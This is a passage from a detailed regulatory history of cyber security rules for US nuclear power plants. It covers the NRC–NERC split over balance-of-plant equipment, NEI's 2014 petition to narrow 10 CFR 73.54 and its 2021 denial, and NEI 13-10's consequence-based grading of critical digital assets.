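Despite its name, the exception process was a way of collecting information. Its steps included no criterion for deciding whether a pump controller fell under the NRC or NERC. Because FERC had left the design of the process to NERC, it reviewed only whether the process would delay compliance too long.

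The schedule gave a plant until the latest of three dates to comply with most of the CIP requirements: 18 months after FERC approved the schedule, 10 months after NERC finished sorting the systems, or, for work that required a shutdown, six months after the first refueling outage that came at least 18 months after approval. NERC planned to finish sorting in eight months, so that the first two dates would coincide.

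Exelon warned that the survey was poorly timed for the NRC's own process. Licensees were only beginning to identify their critical digital assets under section 73.54, and the reasons for an exception would become clearer as that work went on. Exelon wanted NERC to take this into account or keep the exception process open indefinitely. FERC declined to rule on the point when it approved the schedule on March 18, 2010. Exelon's concern was fair, because plants had to decide for the survey which regulator covered a system before they had finished analyzing whether the NRC's rule applied to it.

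On October 15, 2010, NERC reported to FERC that the plants surveyed had placed all of their balance-of-plant systems under the NRC. Two law firms summarized the filing differently. Morgan Lewis reported that NERC had concluded that the NRC's standards covered the entire balance of plant. Balch & Bingham's *NERC Submits Status Report regarding Nuclear Balance-of-Plant Systems* (2010) describes a more tentative position, in which the plants had made that determination but the NRC had not yet confirmed it. NERC could not set a final date until the NRC did so, and any system that the NRC turned down would fall under the CIP standards.

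The owners' answer was predictable, because they had been asking for a single regulator since 2008 and the survey let them name one. Their answers may still be right, but the survey is weak evidence of where an independent engineer would have put the boundary.

### The NRC takes the balance of plant

The NRC's commissioners decided the matter six days after NERC's filing. Annette Vietti-Cook, the NRC's secretary, recorded their decision in *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2010), a short memorandum to the agency's staff dated October 21, 2010, and numbered SRM-COMWCO-10-0001. The commissioners had determined "as a matter of policy" that section 73.54 should include balance-of-plant equipment with "a nexus to radiological health and safety". They said this would enhance nuclear safety and make regulation more efficient, but did not elaborate on either reason. They also stated that the NRC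 had the statutory authority to take on the responsibility.

The commissioners used the presence of a nexus to bring balance-of-plant equipment under the cyber security rule. In 1991, commenters had used the lack of a nexus to keep much of the balance of plant out of the Maintenance Rule, and in 2009 FERC had cited that history to show that the NRC's authority was limited.

They did this by interpreting the rule, without amending its text. They told the staff to inform licensees, NERC and FERC immediately, and to report on how the staff would carry out the decision, including whether the rule needed an amendment. FERC had issued Order 706-B 19 months before the NRC's decision, but later accounts sometimes confuse the sequence. Gross, for example, presents the order as FERC's response to the decision.

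In a November 26, 2010 letter to NERC about the survey, the NRC concluded that no balance-of-plant equipment would fall under the CIP standards, according to Balch & Bingham's *NRC Issues Letter to NERC Regarding CIP Standards and Nuclear Balance* (2010).

The letter was broader than the policy it applied. The commissioners had claimed only equipment with a nexus to radiological safety, which implies that some equipment has none. If the CIP standards did not apply to any of the balance of plant, then neither regulator covered the equipment without a nexus, leaving the gap that FERC had set out to close. Whether this gap matters depends on how much equipment falls into it, which depends on what "nexus" means.

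The CIP standards had little practical effect on this equipment because the NRC took over before the first deadline in NERC's schedule. That deadline, for identifying critical assets, was March 18, 2011, and the main requirements would have followed that September at the earliest. NRC's *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2024), an earlier draft of the guide for newer reactors, describes the 2010 decision as moving assets that FERC's regulations had previously covered. Those regulations formally applied, but nuclear plants did not yet have to protect the assets under them.

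### The reactivity test

The NRC staff paper SECY-10-0153 explained what counts as a nexus. According to Gross, the staff identified the relevant equipment as anything in the balance of plant that could directly or indirectly affect reactivity, and classified it as performing important-to-safety functions.

Reactivity measures how far a reactor is from a steady chain reaction. Each fission releases neutrons, some of which cause further fissions. If *k* is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before, reactivity is (*k* − 1)/*k*. When *k* = 1, reactivity is zero and power holds steady. Power rises when reactivity is positive (about +0.001 at *k* = 1.001) and falls when it is negative (about −0.01 at *k* = 0.99).

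Operators change reactivity with control rods, but the water in the reactor also affects it. In the common American designs, water slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to cause fission, and colder or denser water slows them more effectively. In a boiling water reactor, a surge of feedwater raises reactivity by cooling the core and shrinking the steam bubbles in it. A sudden closing of the turbine's steam valves also raises reactivity, because the pressure rises and the bubbles collapse. In a pressurized water reactor, the steam comes from a separate loop of water. When the turbine's valves close, the turbine draws less heat, so the reactor's own water returns warmer and reactivity tends to fall.

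Because the reactor and the turbine are closely coupled, a device that can abruptly change how much steam the turbine takes, or how much water comes back, can disturb the chain reaction. The main concern for the grid is a sudden loss of output, which mostly the same devices can cause. A test based on effects on the reactor could therefore cover nearly all the equipment that FERC wanted to protect for the sake of the grid. It could still miss a few systems, such as one that could delay a plant's return to service after an outage but could not disturb the reactor while it runs.

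In 2008, NEI argued that the balance of plant came under the rule as *support* equipment, which is in scope only if compromising it would adversely impact a protected function. The staff instead classified it as *important to safety*, a category with no such condition. Controlling feedwater thus became a protected function in its own right, and licensees had to look for devices that supported the feedwater controller or provided a pathway to it, whether or not those devices could affect the reactor's safety systems.

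### Where the plant ends and the grid begins

A plant sends its electricity through a main transformer, which raises the voltage, and then through a breaker into the switchyard, which connects to the transmission lines. Everyone agreed that the lines outside the site belonged to the grid. The switchyard was harder to classify because some of its equipment protects the plant's generator and some protects the transmission network.

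Order 706-B counted a switchyard as part of the nuclear plant if it lay within the area the owner controls. NEI had described a boundary closer to the reactor, with its interim program covering generating equipment up to and including the first breaker between the main transformer and the switchyard. NEI reported that the industry and the NRC had both relied on that boundary when responding to a vulnerability in 2007.

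The cyber security plans that licensees revised in 2011 set the limit in similar terms. They covered equipment under the licensee's control, including electrical distribution equipment out to the first inter-tie with the offsite system. An inter-tie is the point where the plant's electrical system connects to another party's.

The table applies the successive positions to a feedwater controller and two switchyard relays, which detect electrical faults and signal breakers to open. One relay controls the plant's output breaker. The other belongs to the transmission company and protects an outgoing transmission line.

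| Period | Feedwater controller | Relay on the output breaker | Relay on a transmission line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 2009, if the CIP exemption covered the whole plant | No CIP requirements; NRC staff and NEI disagreed about the proposed NRC rule | The same | Possibly exempt from CIP if inside the owner-controlled area |
| From March 2009, under Order 706-B | CIP by default, unless NERC granted an exception | The same | CIP |
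| After the NRC's decision of October 2010 | NRC, because it can affect reactivity | NRC, because opening the breaker cuts off the generator and disturbs the reactor | CIP |

The last column shows that the boundary depends on more than the reactivity test. An attacker who opened several transmission lines could cut the plant off from the grid and force the reactor to shut down, so the line relays can affect reactivity indirectly, just as the output breaker can. NERC still regulates them because they are beyond the inter-tie and the licensee does not control them. Without this limit, the word "indirectly" would extend the NRC's rule far into the transmission network.

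### What closing the gap cost

The decision lengthened the NRC lists, but nobody has published a count that separates balance-of-plant assets from the rest. Gross reports that the reactivity wording brought in "a considerable number of digital assets". NEI's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants* maintains that most listed assets have no connection to radiological safety or security, but that claim covers all assets under the rule, so it doesn't show how much of the growth came from the 2010 decision.

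Suppose a plant's feedwater system has 24 devices: three controllers, 12 digital sensors, six digital valve positioners, two operator displays and one engineering workstation. A plant that followed the NRC staff's statements of 2008 might have listed none of them for their role in generating power. Under the reactivity test, the plant would list the controllers, any sensors and positioners that could disrupt the flow of water, and the workstation, because it is a pathway to the controllers. A cautious licensee would list all 24 and then move on to the turbine controls, the generator's voltage regulator and the condenser.

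The plants would have had to do some of this work anyway, because under Order 706-B the same devices would have gone through NERC's process for identifying critical assets. NERC's list would probably have been shorter, since it could leave out isolated devices that the NRC's guide kept in scope. Gross adds that the licensees that read "affecting reactivity" most cautiously listed more equipment than a non-nuclear power station has to cover under NERC's more recent standards.

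A failure in 2012 shows the benefit of the NRC's 2010 decision. On November 9, operators manually shut down Unit 2 of the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania after its integrated control system failed. Control Global's *Are nuclear plants cyber secure* (2012) says the system controlled feedwater, among other things, and was not a safety system. The cause was unclear, and the report gives no indication of an attack. The failure concerned both regulators because it forced a reactor shutdown and took 1,250 megawatts off the grid. Under the 2010 decision, a plant protects such a system once and answers to one inspector for it.

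A radiological safety rule may not have been the right place for all of the power-generating equipment. If the safety systems work, the worst result of a compromised feedwater controller is usually an unplanned shutdown, which plants are designed to handle. A government analysis held by the National Security Archive found that the grid could manage the loss of a single reactor in most circumstances, and that the worst cascading effect at peak demand would perhaps be rolling blackouts. That finding does not cover a simultaneous attack on the same model of controller at several plants, and the risk of such an attack is a better reason to require protection than the loss of one reactor.

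The NRC had good reason to prefer one regulator, but it could have had one without such long lists of systems to protect. The lists were long because the NRC included equipment that could affect reactivity "indirectly", and set no minimum size for the effect and no time limit within which it had to occur. In 2008 NEI had argued that the NRC covered practically the whole plant. By 2014 it was complaining that the rule covered too much, and in 2020 it proposed a time limit of this kind.

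### The division today

The NRC still regulates the cyber security of the balance of plant at operating reactors, and NERC's standards apply on the grid side of the boundary. NERC has also replaced the exemption that caused the dispute. *CIP-002-5.1* exempts "systems, structures, and components" that the NRC regulates under a cyber security plan required by section 73.54. For Canadian plants, it still exempts cyber assets throughout the facility.

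The new wording removes the ambiguity about "facilities" and ties the exemption to the licensee's plan. A system that the plan does not cover is not exempt, and the CIP standards may apply to it. The wording is less clear about a device that the licensee has assessed under its plan and left off the list. The NRC arguably still regulates that device, because inspectors can challenge the decision to exclude it, but the licensee has no duty to protect it.

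NERC's more recent standard, *CIP-003-10*, still refers to section 73.54 in its exemption. This could cause a problem for new reactors, whose owners may be able to choose the NRC's newer cyber rule, section 73.110, instead. A plant that did so would have an NRC cyber security plan, but not under the section named in the exemption. Read literally, the CIP standards would then apply to its generating equipment alongside the NRC's rule, the double regulation the industry objected to in 2008.

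## The industry petition to narrow the rule, 2014 to 2021

On June 12, 2014, NEI petitioned the NRC to rewrite the part of section 73.54 that determines which equipment a plant must protect. Anyone can file a petition for rulemaking to ask the agency to issue, change or withdraw a regulation. The NRC docketed NEI's petition that September as PRM-73-18 and published its denial on August 10, 2021.

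Pietrangelo (2014), in *Petition to Amend 10 CFR 73.54*, made the request as NEI's chief nuclear officer. He proposed replacing the four categories in paragraph (a)(1) with two. Licensees would protect digital systems and networks associated with:

- equipment that is "necessary to prevent significant core damage and spent fuel sabotage"; or
- equipment whose failure would cause a reactor scram, or sudden shutdown.

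NEI added the second category, the scram category, so that each site would keep a single cyber security regulator. It acknowledged that the commissioners' 2010 decision on the balance of plant had taken the rule beyond what was strictly needed to prevent sabotage. But without this category, much of the power-generating equipment would have gone back to NERC's standards.

The amendment would have deleted the separate categories for important-to-safety, security, emergency preparedness and support functions. A system in one of those categories would have stayed in scope only if it also met one of the two new tests. NEI said licensees would protect the devices that fell out of scope "consistent with prudent business practices", so the NRC would no longer enforce their protection under section 73.54.

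### The purpose of the rule

NEI argued that the cyber rule exists to prevent radiological sabotage, and that a power reactor does this by preventing significant core damage and spent fuel sabotage. By this argument, a device that cannot contribute to either outcome is outside the rule's purpose. As evidence, Pietrangelo quoted two NRC officials. Richard Correia, director of the agency's security policy division, wrote in January 2010 that the "primary intent" was to protect systems whose compromise could lead to sabotage. Commissioner William Ostendorff described the rule in similar terms that September. NEI said the 2009 wording covered devices outside this purpose, and complained that the NRC had added that wording to the final rule without giving the public a chance to comment.

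The NRC replied that the 2009 text was a "logical outgrowth" of the 2006 proposal. An agency may legally skip a second round of comment when its final text meets that standard.

The 2006 proposal also fits NEI's argument poorly because it already covered security and emergency preparedness, which go beyond core damage. NEI's amendment would have dropped emergency preparedness, making the rule narrower than the draft whose intent the amendment was supposed to restore. The officials' statements are better evidence for NEI, but both came after the final rule, and a system that "could lead to" sabotage may do so indirectly.

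### Target sets and the other forms of attack

The five parts of the design basis threat are a physical assault, an insider, a vehicle bomb on land, a vehicle bomb on water, and a cyber attack. NEI complained that plants had to protect a much larger set of equipment against a cyber attack than against the other four, even though the cyber program is legally part of the physical protection program.

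Plants use target sets to identify the smaller group of equipment. A target set is a combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably lead to significant core damage unless operators took extraordinary measures. For example, a core might overheat only if two cooling pumps failed and nobody could open a certain valve by hand. The two pumps and the manual action would then form a target set. An attacker would have to defeat all three, so the guards could prevent core damage by saving any one of them.

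Pietrangelo took the wording of the amendment from the NRC's requirement for vehicle barriers, which must keep a bomb far enough away to protect the equipment needed to prevent core damage. NEI wanted the same equipment to define the scope of the cyber rule.

The NRC agreed that target sets define what a plant must protect from *physical* attack. Its regulations also require licensees to consider cyber attacks when they develop target sets. The agency said this requirement only identifies cyber attack as a type of threat that licensees must protect the sets against, and that it should not be used to define the scope of the cyber rule.

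That reply explains what the regulations mean, but not why the two scopes should differ. One public commenter, whose comment the NRC (2021) summarized in its denial, came closer to a reason by asking the agency to re-examine redundancy and common-cause failures for cyber security. A bomb damages what is near it, but malicious code can reach two pumps at opposite ends of a plant if technicians service both controllers with the same laptop. The target set includes the pumps but probably not the laptop.

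A plant could deal with this by tracing the digital connections to everything in its target sets. Licensees had already begun to do so under their sixth interim milestone, which covered digital assets that could affect target set equipment. Target sets could therefore have been a reasonable starting point for a narrower rule, as long as licensees also listed the devices that an attacker could use to reach the equipment in them.

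### Direct and indirect harm

NEI's practical complaint was about the devices on the lists. Pietrangelo's examples were fax machines, radios, pagers, hand-held calibration devices, digital indicators on non-safety equipment, and the calculators that emergency staff use. At a closed briefing in February 2014, NEI showed the commissioners the results of an industry benchmarking exercise, in which less than 10 percent of the listed assets were associated with safety-related functions and less than 1 percent had a nexus to radiological sabotage.

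The 1 percent figure depends on what counts as a nexus, which was the point in dispute. The NRC agreed that a cyber program must prevent core damage and spent fuel sabotage, but said the program must also protect assets that could cause these harms indirectly.

Attack pathways, such as the maintenance laptop at the imaginary plant, are the simplest example. The NRC pointed out that in 2006 it had described the proposed requirements as meant to minimize both attack pathways and the consequences of an attack.

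Other devices matter because operators rely on them when something has gone wrong. One commenter complained that inspectors were treating backup valve position indicators as CDAs, which added "hundreds of components" to the program. The commenter argued that a corrupted indicator might delay the operators' response but would not affect plant safety. The effect of a delay depends on how much time the operators have and what else they can check. The NRC did not take a position on the indicators and left the question to each licensee's analysis.

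Emergency preparedness systems, such as telephones, do not meet NEI's test because they do not prevent core damage. The NRC included them to limit the harm after an attack. The legal definition of radiological sabotage supports that choice because, as Pietrangelo noted, it covers deliberate acts that could "directly or indirectly" endanger the public through radiation. Someone who blocks an evacuation notice during a release endangers the public even if they did not cause the release.

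The NRC and NEI were closer on attack pathways than the NRC's reply suggests. The NRC described the petition as limiting protection to assets that could *directly* cause core damage or spent fuel sabotage, or whose failure would cause a scram. NEI's proposed text did not use the word "directly" and kept the phrase "associated with". NEI explained that licensees would have to protect any digital system if an attack on it would impair the equipment that prevents core damage, a description that fits the maintenance laptop.

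But NEI also wanted to delete the support category, and Pietrangelo complained in the cover letter about assets with "no direct relationship" to sabotage. A licensee that wanted a shorter list could have cited both as reasons to leave the laptop out. If the NRC had accepted the amendment, it would have needed to settle this in the text.

### The six assets under both tests

The table applies NEI's proposed test and the NRC's 2021 reading of the existing rule to the same imaginary plant.

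| Asset | NEI's proposed test | The NRC's test |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection processor | Yes, because it helps prevent core damage | Yes, because it performs a safety-related function |
| Feedwater controller | Yes, because its failure would cause a scram | Yes, because it can affect reactivity |
| Turbine vibration monitor | No | No |
| Maintenance laptop | Yes on NEI's explanation, but open to argument | Yes, because it is an attack pathway |
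| Emergency fax machine | No | Depends on the site's analysis |
| Badge-access server | Only if preventing core damage depends on it | Yes, because its compromise could harm a security function |

NEI's list has three or four assets and the NRC's has four or five. The fax machine and the badge-access server account for the difference.

The badge-access server is the harder of the two to classify. NEI would have removed the whole category of security functions, but an intruder who gets through a locked door may reach the equipment in a target set. A licensee could leave the server off the list if the plant's guards and barriers would stop the intruder anyway. One commenter suggested that the rule name "credited security system equipment", meaning the security equipment that a plant's protection relies on, alongside target sets. That wording would have made the server's status much clearer.

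The gap between the two tests widens when each asset represents a whole system. In the earlier example of three systems, the NRC's test covers 99 devices if the licensee screens the emergency response center carefully and 127 if it doesn't. NEI's test covers 87 devices if the badge system is included and 32 if it isn't. It covers none of the response center's devices because none of them prevents core damage or causes a scram.

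NEI's test would also have shortened the balance-of-plant list. A controller that could shift reactor power by only 3 percent would not normally cause a scram, so NEI's wording would have excluded it.

### Why the lists were so long

The NRC blamed the long lists on licensees' caution rather than the rule, but the record of early inspections complicates that explanation.

By March 1, 2014, the NRC had carried out 24 inspections of the interim milestones. Pietrangelo reported that inspectors found 20 violations at 17 sites under the second milestone, the main step for identifying assets, and another 13 related to asset identification under the sixth. All were of low safety significance. NEI argued that these 33 violations showed the rule's wording was unclear even with guidance the NRC had endorsed.

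The NRC answered that it had phased in the program so that licensees could find and correct such mistakes before full implementation. It did not cite a violation if the licensee had made a "good faith" effort to comply. But it also warned that failing to identify assets correctly could lead to violations, so licensees still had a reason to list devices they were unsure about.

The violations also suggest that many licensees could not tell which devices the rule covered, and so produced lists that were too long and still incomplete. Inspectors found problems at 17 sites while the industry was listing hundreds or thousands of devices per plant. If licensees had only been too cautious, inspectors should have found few missing assets. It is also possible, though it seems less likely, that some plants listed too much and others too little.

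The NRC's own inspectors may have added to the confusion by applying the rule unevenly. Acting secretary Wesley Held recorded that when the commissioners approved the denial in 2021, they told the staff that the final inspection guidance should help ensure consistency across the agency's regions. Uneven inspections would help explain that instruction.

In 2021, the NRC also gave licensees more flexibility than its first guide had, since the guide's worst-case analysis ignored existing protective measures. Two commenters argued that physical protection, network isolation and routine maintenance already protected most digital equipment. The NRC replied that a licensee need not add security controls to a CDA if a site-specific analysis shows that existing controls protect it from cyber attack. This lowers the cost of keeping a device on the CDA list but does not remove it from the list.

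The long lists came partly from the NRC's guide and inspections and partly from the licensees' caution, so they were an implementation problem only if "implementation" includes all three. The regulation's wording also contributed, because it left so much for the guide and the inspectors to settle.

### What the NRC had expected

Two commenters said the rule had cost far more than the NRC predicted. The NRC agreed and attributed the higher cost to the unexpectedly large number of critical digital assets. It gave neither its original estimate of that number nor a revised cost.

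The cost estimate appears in the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis and Backfit Analysis*, which covers the whole package of power reactor security requirements issued in 2009. In a 2008 version, the staff estimated that complying with section 73.54 would cost each site about $1.2 million up front and $275,000 a year. For 65 sites, that came to $77.6 million up front and $17.9 million a year. Over 30 years, the cyber rule accounted for about half the estimated cost of the package.

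An appendix, the NRC's *Incremental Licensee Activities and Cost Equations for Individual Provisions*, breaks down the estimate for each site:

| Item | One-time cost | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the cyber security plan | $19,200 | None |
| Assessment and program setup (5,000 hours) | $600,000 | None |
| Equipment and installation | $375,000 | None |
| One hour of training for 2,000 people | $200,000 | $200,000 |
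| Equipment maintenance | None | $75,000 |
| Total | $1,194,200 | $275,000 |

This calculation does not account for the number of digital assets. The 5,000 hours for assessment and setup would allow 50 hours per device at a plant with 100 CDAs, but only 2.5 hours per device at a plant with 2,000. The annual estimate also includes no staff time for reviewing the equipment list or keeping its records up to date, though a longer list means more of that work every year.

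Figures for actual costs are harder to find. Two licensees told the commissioners in February 2014 that their spending, including what they still expected to spend, substantially exceeded the 2008 estimate. Pietrangelo did not give their figures. He also described the less obvious cost of checking more people when the list of protected systems grows. People with administrative control over those systems need criminal and credit checks at least every three years and a psychological reassessment every five. The NRC said it knew of no data showing that the cyber rule had caused significant unwarranted costs of this kind.

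The NRC's trouble with cost estimates went beyond this rule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2014) that the NRC's procedures did not adequately support reliable estimates. In 2021, the NRC said it was reviewing how it estimated the cost of new rules.

A better cost estimate might not have changed the 2009 decision. The NRC had described the benefits of the security package only in words, because putting a dollar value on them would have required estimating how often people attempt sabotage and how often they succeed. Without that value, the NRC had no clear way to judge what cost would be too high. But a trial count at one or two plants could have shown the NRC how many devices its wording would cover before the rule was final.

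### The public comments

The NRC received 19 comment submissions by the December 8, 2014 deadline. Fifteen supported the petition, two opposed it, and two made other observations about the rule's language.

Plant owners were well represented in the NRC's list of submissions, which includes Entergy, FirstEnergy and Pacific Gas and Electric. Two other owners, Duke Energy and Southern Nuclear Operating Company, endorsed the petition in separate 2014 letters, both titled *Petition to Amend Cyber Security Requirements*. Plant owners knew what the rule required in practice, but they were also paying to comply with it, so the 15-to-2 count is weak evidence of who was right.

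Nine submissions gave examples of equipment the commenters thought should be out of scope, such as cameras, business computers and wireless crane controls. Others complained that security work was taking money from plant modifications that could improve safety. Two commenters wanted the rule's treatment of scrams and other plant disturbances to focus on attacks from outside the protected area, the controlled zone around a plant's important equipment. The NRC rejected this because licensees must also consider threats from inside.

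The opponents warned that the amendment would roll back protections essential to nuclear safety. They argued that attacks on safety-related and important-to-safety functions can cause or contribute to a core melt. They also said that a plant could not meet its duty to notify emergency responders if an attacker had compromised its emergency systems. One opponent added that the change would make plants more dependent on power from the grid, and so more exposed to a long outage. The NRC generally agreed with these comments.

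The objection about emergency responders is the strongest of these, since NEI's text did not cover communication systems. The objection about core melts is weaker because NEI would have kept any equipment needed to prevent one in scope. The opponents needed an example of a device that could contribute to a melt but that NEI's test would exclude. The backup valve indicators might have been such a device, if operators depended on them during an accident.

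One opponent of the petition thought the existing rule was too weak. The commenter criticized the NRC's cyber review of a control system upgrade at the Oconee plant and called for a comprehensive study of how safety and non-safety devices could affect each other. The commenter also warned, as the NRC's first guide had, that infected media can cross an air gap. The NRC agreed that granting the petition could reduce protection, but considered its current requirements robust.

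Criticism continued outside the formal comments. A Control Global commentary argued that the industry should examine more systems, because researchers were finding new weaknesses in industrial control equipment almost every week. In March 2018, the Department of Homeland Security blamed Russia for a series of cyber attacks aimed at nuclear plants and other utilities. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists then called the petition "foolhardy at best" and urged the NRC to reject it, according to CyberTalk (2018). The attacks were good evidence that someone was interested in nuclear plants, but they did not settle whether devices such as pagers and calculators belonged on the equipment list.

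### The decision

The petition was still pending in July 2020, when Lopez wrote to NEI on the NRC's behalf (*Status Update*, 2020). By then the NRC had completed its first inspections of every plant's cyber program. It had also assessed its own program in 2019, and that assessment recommended changing guidance instead of the rule. The commission's three members approved denying the petition in June 2021 (NRC, *Commission Voting Record*, 2021).

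The NRC concluded that NEI had not presented enough new information to justify changing the regulation, and that revised guidance could resolve the remaining problems. In 2014, NEI had considered relying on guidance but decided against it. Pietrangelo argued that revising the NRC's guide and NEI 10-04 would not provide the same long-term consistency as amending the rule.

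## Grading listed assets by consequence, 2013 to 2017

NEI had already begun work on a remedy that required no rule change when it filed its petition in June 2014. Its guide NEI 13-10 keeps every asset on the list but lets the licensee match the protection to the harm a compromise could do. The NRC's *Endorsement of NEI 13-10, "Cyber Security Control Assessments," Revision 0* (2014) dates the first version to December 2013. By August 2017, NEI had reached Revision 6.

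### The work behind each listed asset

A licensee had to assess each listed device against a catalog of security controls, such as password rules, audit logs and limits on remote access. *A Study on Effective Implementation of Security Controls to Critical Digital Assets* (Cha, Roh and colleagues, 2018) reports more than 100 controls per asset in South Korea, which modeled its requirements on the NRC's guide. For each control, the licensee had to document that the control was in place, that another measure protected the device equally well, or that the control did not apply. At 100 controls each, the 127 devices in the earlier example would need 12,700 decisions.

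Many of these decisions did little for security. A badge reader, for example, only queries the security computer about whether the badge's owner may enter, and Cha and colleagues found many of the required controls useless for it. They also objected that the catalog treated all assets as equally risky, although losing emergency power is more serious for a plant than losing wind readings.

Licensees could not skip the controls, because they had committed to the catalog in their cyber security plans. The plans allowed a substitute that protected the asset at least as well. NEI relied on that clause, arguing that for a low-consequence asset, a short set of baseline protections works as well as the full set of technical controls.

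NEI's claim that lower protection was equivalent is hard to accept literally, because a device without a password is easier to misuse than the same device with one. The argument works better as a claim about risk. An attacker who can do little harm with a device, and has few ways to reach it, poses no more danger than one facing a well-defended but more important device. The plans' wording did not allow an argument about risk, so NEI had to argue that the protection was equivalent.

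### Four categories

The Nuclear Energy Institute set out four categories in Revision 5, of February 2017. The assessment team considers them in this order:

1. **Emergency preparedness.** Does the asset serve only emergency preparedness functions, and could staff perform those functions by an independent means soon enough to avoid harm?
2. **Balance of plant.** Did the licensee answer yes to the fifth screening question in NEI 10-04, on equipment that can affect reactivity, and no to the other five?
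3. **Indirect.** Would the plant detect a compromise and compensate for it before a safety or security function suffered? The asset must also not be the only indicator or alarm that staff rely on for a safety or security decision.
4. **Direct.** Every other asset falls here.

An emergency asset with no suitable alternative goes on to the indirect test. If an asset performs several functions, the most serious one determines its category.

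A licensee has to justify placing an asset in a lower category but not classifying it as direct, so an unclear case gets the full catalog of controls. This default is safe, but it gives cautious licensees the same incentive that had lengthened the lists.

The licensee also cannot rely on redundancy when classifying assets. For example, it cannot classify one pump's controller as indirect on the grounds that a second pump would still run, because the same malicious code could disable both.

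For emergency equipment, the alternative can be a manual procedure, a non-digital device, or a digital device that would survive the same attack. NEI's example of an independent pair is a satellite phone and a telephone system that runs through the plant's own exchange. The licensee must write the alternative into a plan or procedure, train staff to use it, and check the equipment often enough to discover a problem in time.

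Balance-of-plant assets need no analysis of detection time. NEI gave three reasons why compromising one could not harm a safety function: accident analyses already cover its failure, operators are trained to keep the plant within safety limits, and the safety equipment is isolated from balance-of-plant assets. A licensee can verify the isolation, but the accident analyses are less reassuring because an analysis of one failed controller may not cover an attacker who manipulates the feedwater and the turbine together.

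### The minimum protections

Assets in the lower categories need the following protections in place of the full set of technical controls.

| Minimum protection | Emergency preparedness | Balance of plant and indirect |
|---|---|---|
| a. A location inside the plant's protected or vital area, or equivalent physical controls | Not required | Required |
| b. No wireless networking on the asset or anything connected to it | Not required | Required |
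| c. An air gap or a device that enforces isolation, such as a one-way link | Not required | Required, with exceptions |
| d. Controls on portable media and mobile devices | Required | Required |
| e. A review of each change before staff make it | Required | Required |
| f. Periodic checks that the equipment works | Required | Required |
| g. Continuing checks that these protections remain in place | Required | Required |

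The exceptions to the isolation requirement cover equipment that has to communicate with the outside, such as radios and telephone exchanges. These systems must not give an attacker a route to isolated equipment.

A balance-of-plant asset that could cause a scram needs six more controls, which cover account management, least privilege (giving users no more access than they need), failed logins, authentication policies, passwords and software updates. These controls apply only "where technically feasible". Cha and colleagues explain that if an installed device cannot support a control, the licensee can document that fact and does not need a substitute.

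NEI added the six controls to match NERC's standards. According to the text of Revision 6, which Gross reproduced in the 2020 proposal, they apply only to some balance-of-plant equipment because the licensees' plans also cover devices that could disturb the reactor without shutting it down, and FERC had no particular interest in those.

With the minimum protections in place, a plant must still address the catalog's remaining operational and management controls. Revision 5 added a template for doing so through existing plant programs.

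### Ready-made assessments for direct assets

Direct assets still need the full catalog, but a licensee can assess similar devices as a group or rely on a control that another device provides. In December 2014, the Nuclear Energy Institute's Revision 2 added descriptions of classes of direct asset, with a completed assessment table for each. The licensee finds the class that matches its device and addresses the controls marked as applicable in its table.

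Cha and colleagues list six classes from Revision 5. They differ in how someone can read or change the device:

- In class A.1, changing any setting takes maintenance and test equipment. Some digital pressure transmitters work this way.
- In classes A.2 and A.3, staff can also change operating settings at a panel on the device.
- In class B.1, other equipment can read data from the device over a serial link, a simple wired connection.
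- In class B.2, the link can also carry commands that operate the device's outputs.
- In class B.3, someone can reconfigure the device over the link or through a local port.

These classes do not depend on consequence. A pressure transmitter that can trigger a reactor shutdown is assigned the same table as an identical one with a lesser role, if both are direct assets. Plants can share their classifications, though NEI warns that two devices with the same model number may have different digital capabilities.

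### What changed between revisions

Revision 0 of the Nuclear Energy Institute's guidance had only two categories, direct and indirect, plus a separate route for emergency equipment. Its examples of direct assets included digital feedwater controls, turbine controls and anything that could change the plant's electrical output by 300 megawatts in less than 15 minutes. Much of the power-generating equipment therefore needed the full catalog of security controls. The 300-megawatt threshold measures an effect on the grid rather than a radiological hazard.

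Revision 1 added a blank assessment form and worked examples. Revision 3 removed some examples of direct assets and introduced a lighter process for some balance-of-plant equipment. By Revision 5, the feedwater and turbine controls were no longer on the direct list, but it still included the governors on the turbine-driven auxiliary feedwater pumps, which supply cooling water when the main system cannot. Removing those controls was probably the most important change for a typical plant, because it separated equipment that makes electricity from similar equipment that cools the reactor in an accident.

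Revision 5 also changed the indirect test to protect "safety-related" functions instead of "safety" functions. The NRC rejected the change in *Nuclear Energy Institute 13-10, "Cyber Security Control Assessments," Revision 5*, a letter of July 21, 2017. In accidents outside the main accident chapter of their safety reports, plants rely on some equipment that is not formally safety-related. Under the new wording, licensees would not have classified that equipment's digital controls as direct, even though compromising them could significantly affect safety.

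The NRC told NEI to restore the old term, "safety", and define it. Safety functions would include the work of any equipment, safety-related or not, that a plant relies on to preserve the reactor coolant boundary, shut down the reactor and keep it shut down, or prevent or limit a serious release. The Gross markup shows that Revision 6 went back to "safety", and the NRC accepted that revision on September 7, 2017. Without that one-word change, some devices would have had seven minimum protections instead of the full catalog.

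### Can the plant notice and respond in time?

The indirect test is a comparison of times. Let *d* be the longest time a compromise could go undetected, *c* the time staff need to put a compensating measure in place, and *h* the shortest time before a safety or security function suffers. The asset passes if

*d* + *c* < *h*.

NEI expresses the same test as four steps rather than a formula. The licensee determines how much time is available, documents how staff would detect a compromise, documents how they would compensate for it in every operating mode, and justifies the conclusion that staff would do both in time.

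A plant can change an asset's category by changing an inspection schedule. For example, suppose a room of reactor protection electronics would overheat six hours after its air conditioning controller failed. If an operator reads a separate thermometer every two hours and setting up portable fans takes one hour, the worst case is 2 + 1 = 3 hours, so the controller passes. If the operator read the thermometer only every eight hours, the worst case would be nine hours and the controller would be direct.

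NEI later complicated the test by rewording its first criterion. Revision 0 was clearer, because it required only that compromising the asset have no *direct* impact on safety-related or security functions. Revision 5 requires that the compromise "would not have an adverse impact" on those functions. Read literally, this makes the comparison of times pointless, because there would be no harm to prevent. The sensible reading is that no harm would follow once staff had responded.

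The comparison assumes that staff would recognize a compromise. NEI accepts any routine check that the equipment works, but such checks are good at finding broken devices and poor at finding ones that an attacker has altered. The two-hour figure is credible because the thermometer is separate from the air conditioning controller. If the controller also supplied the temperature reading, an attacker could display a normal temperature while the room heated up.

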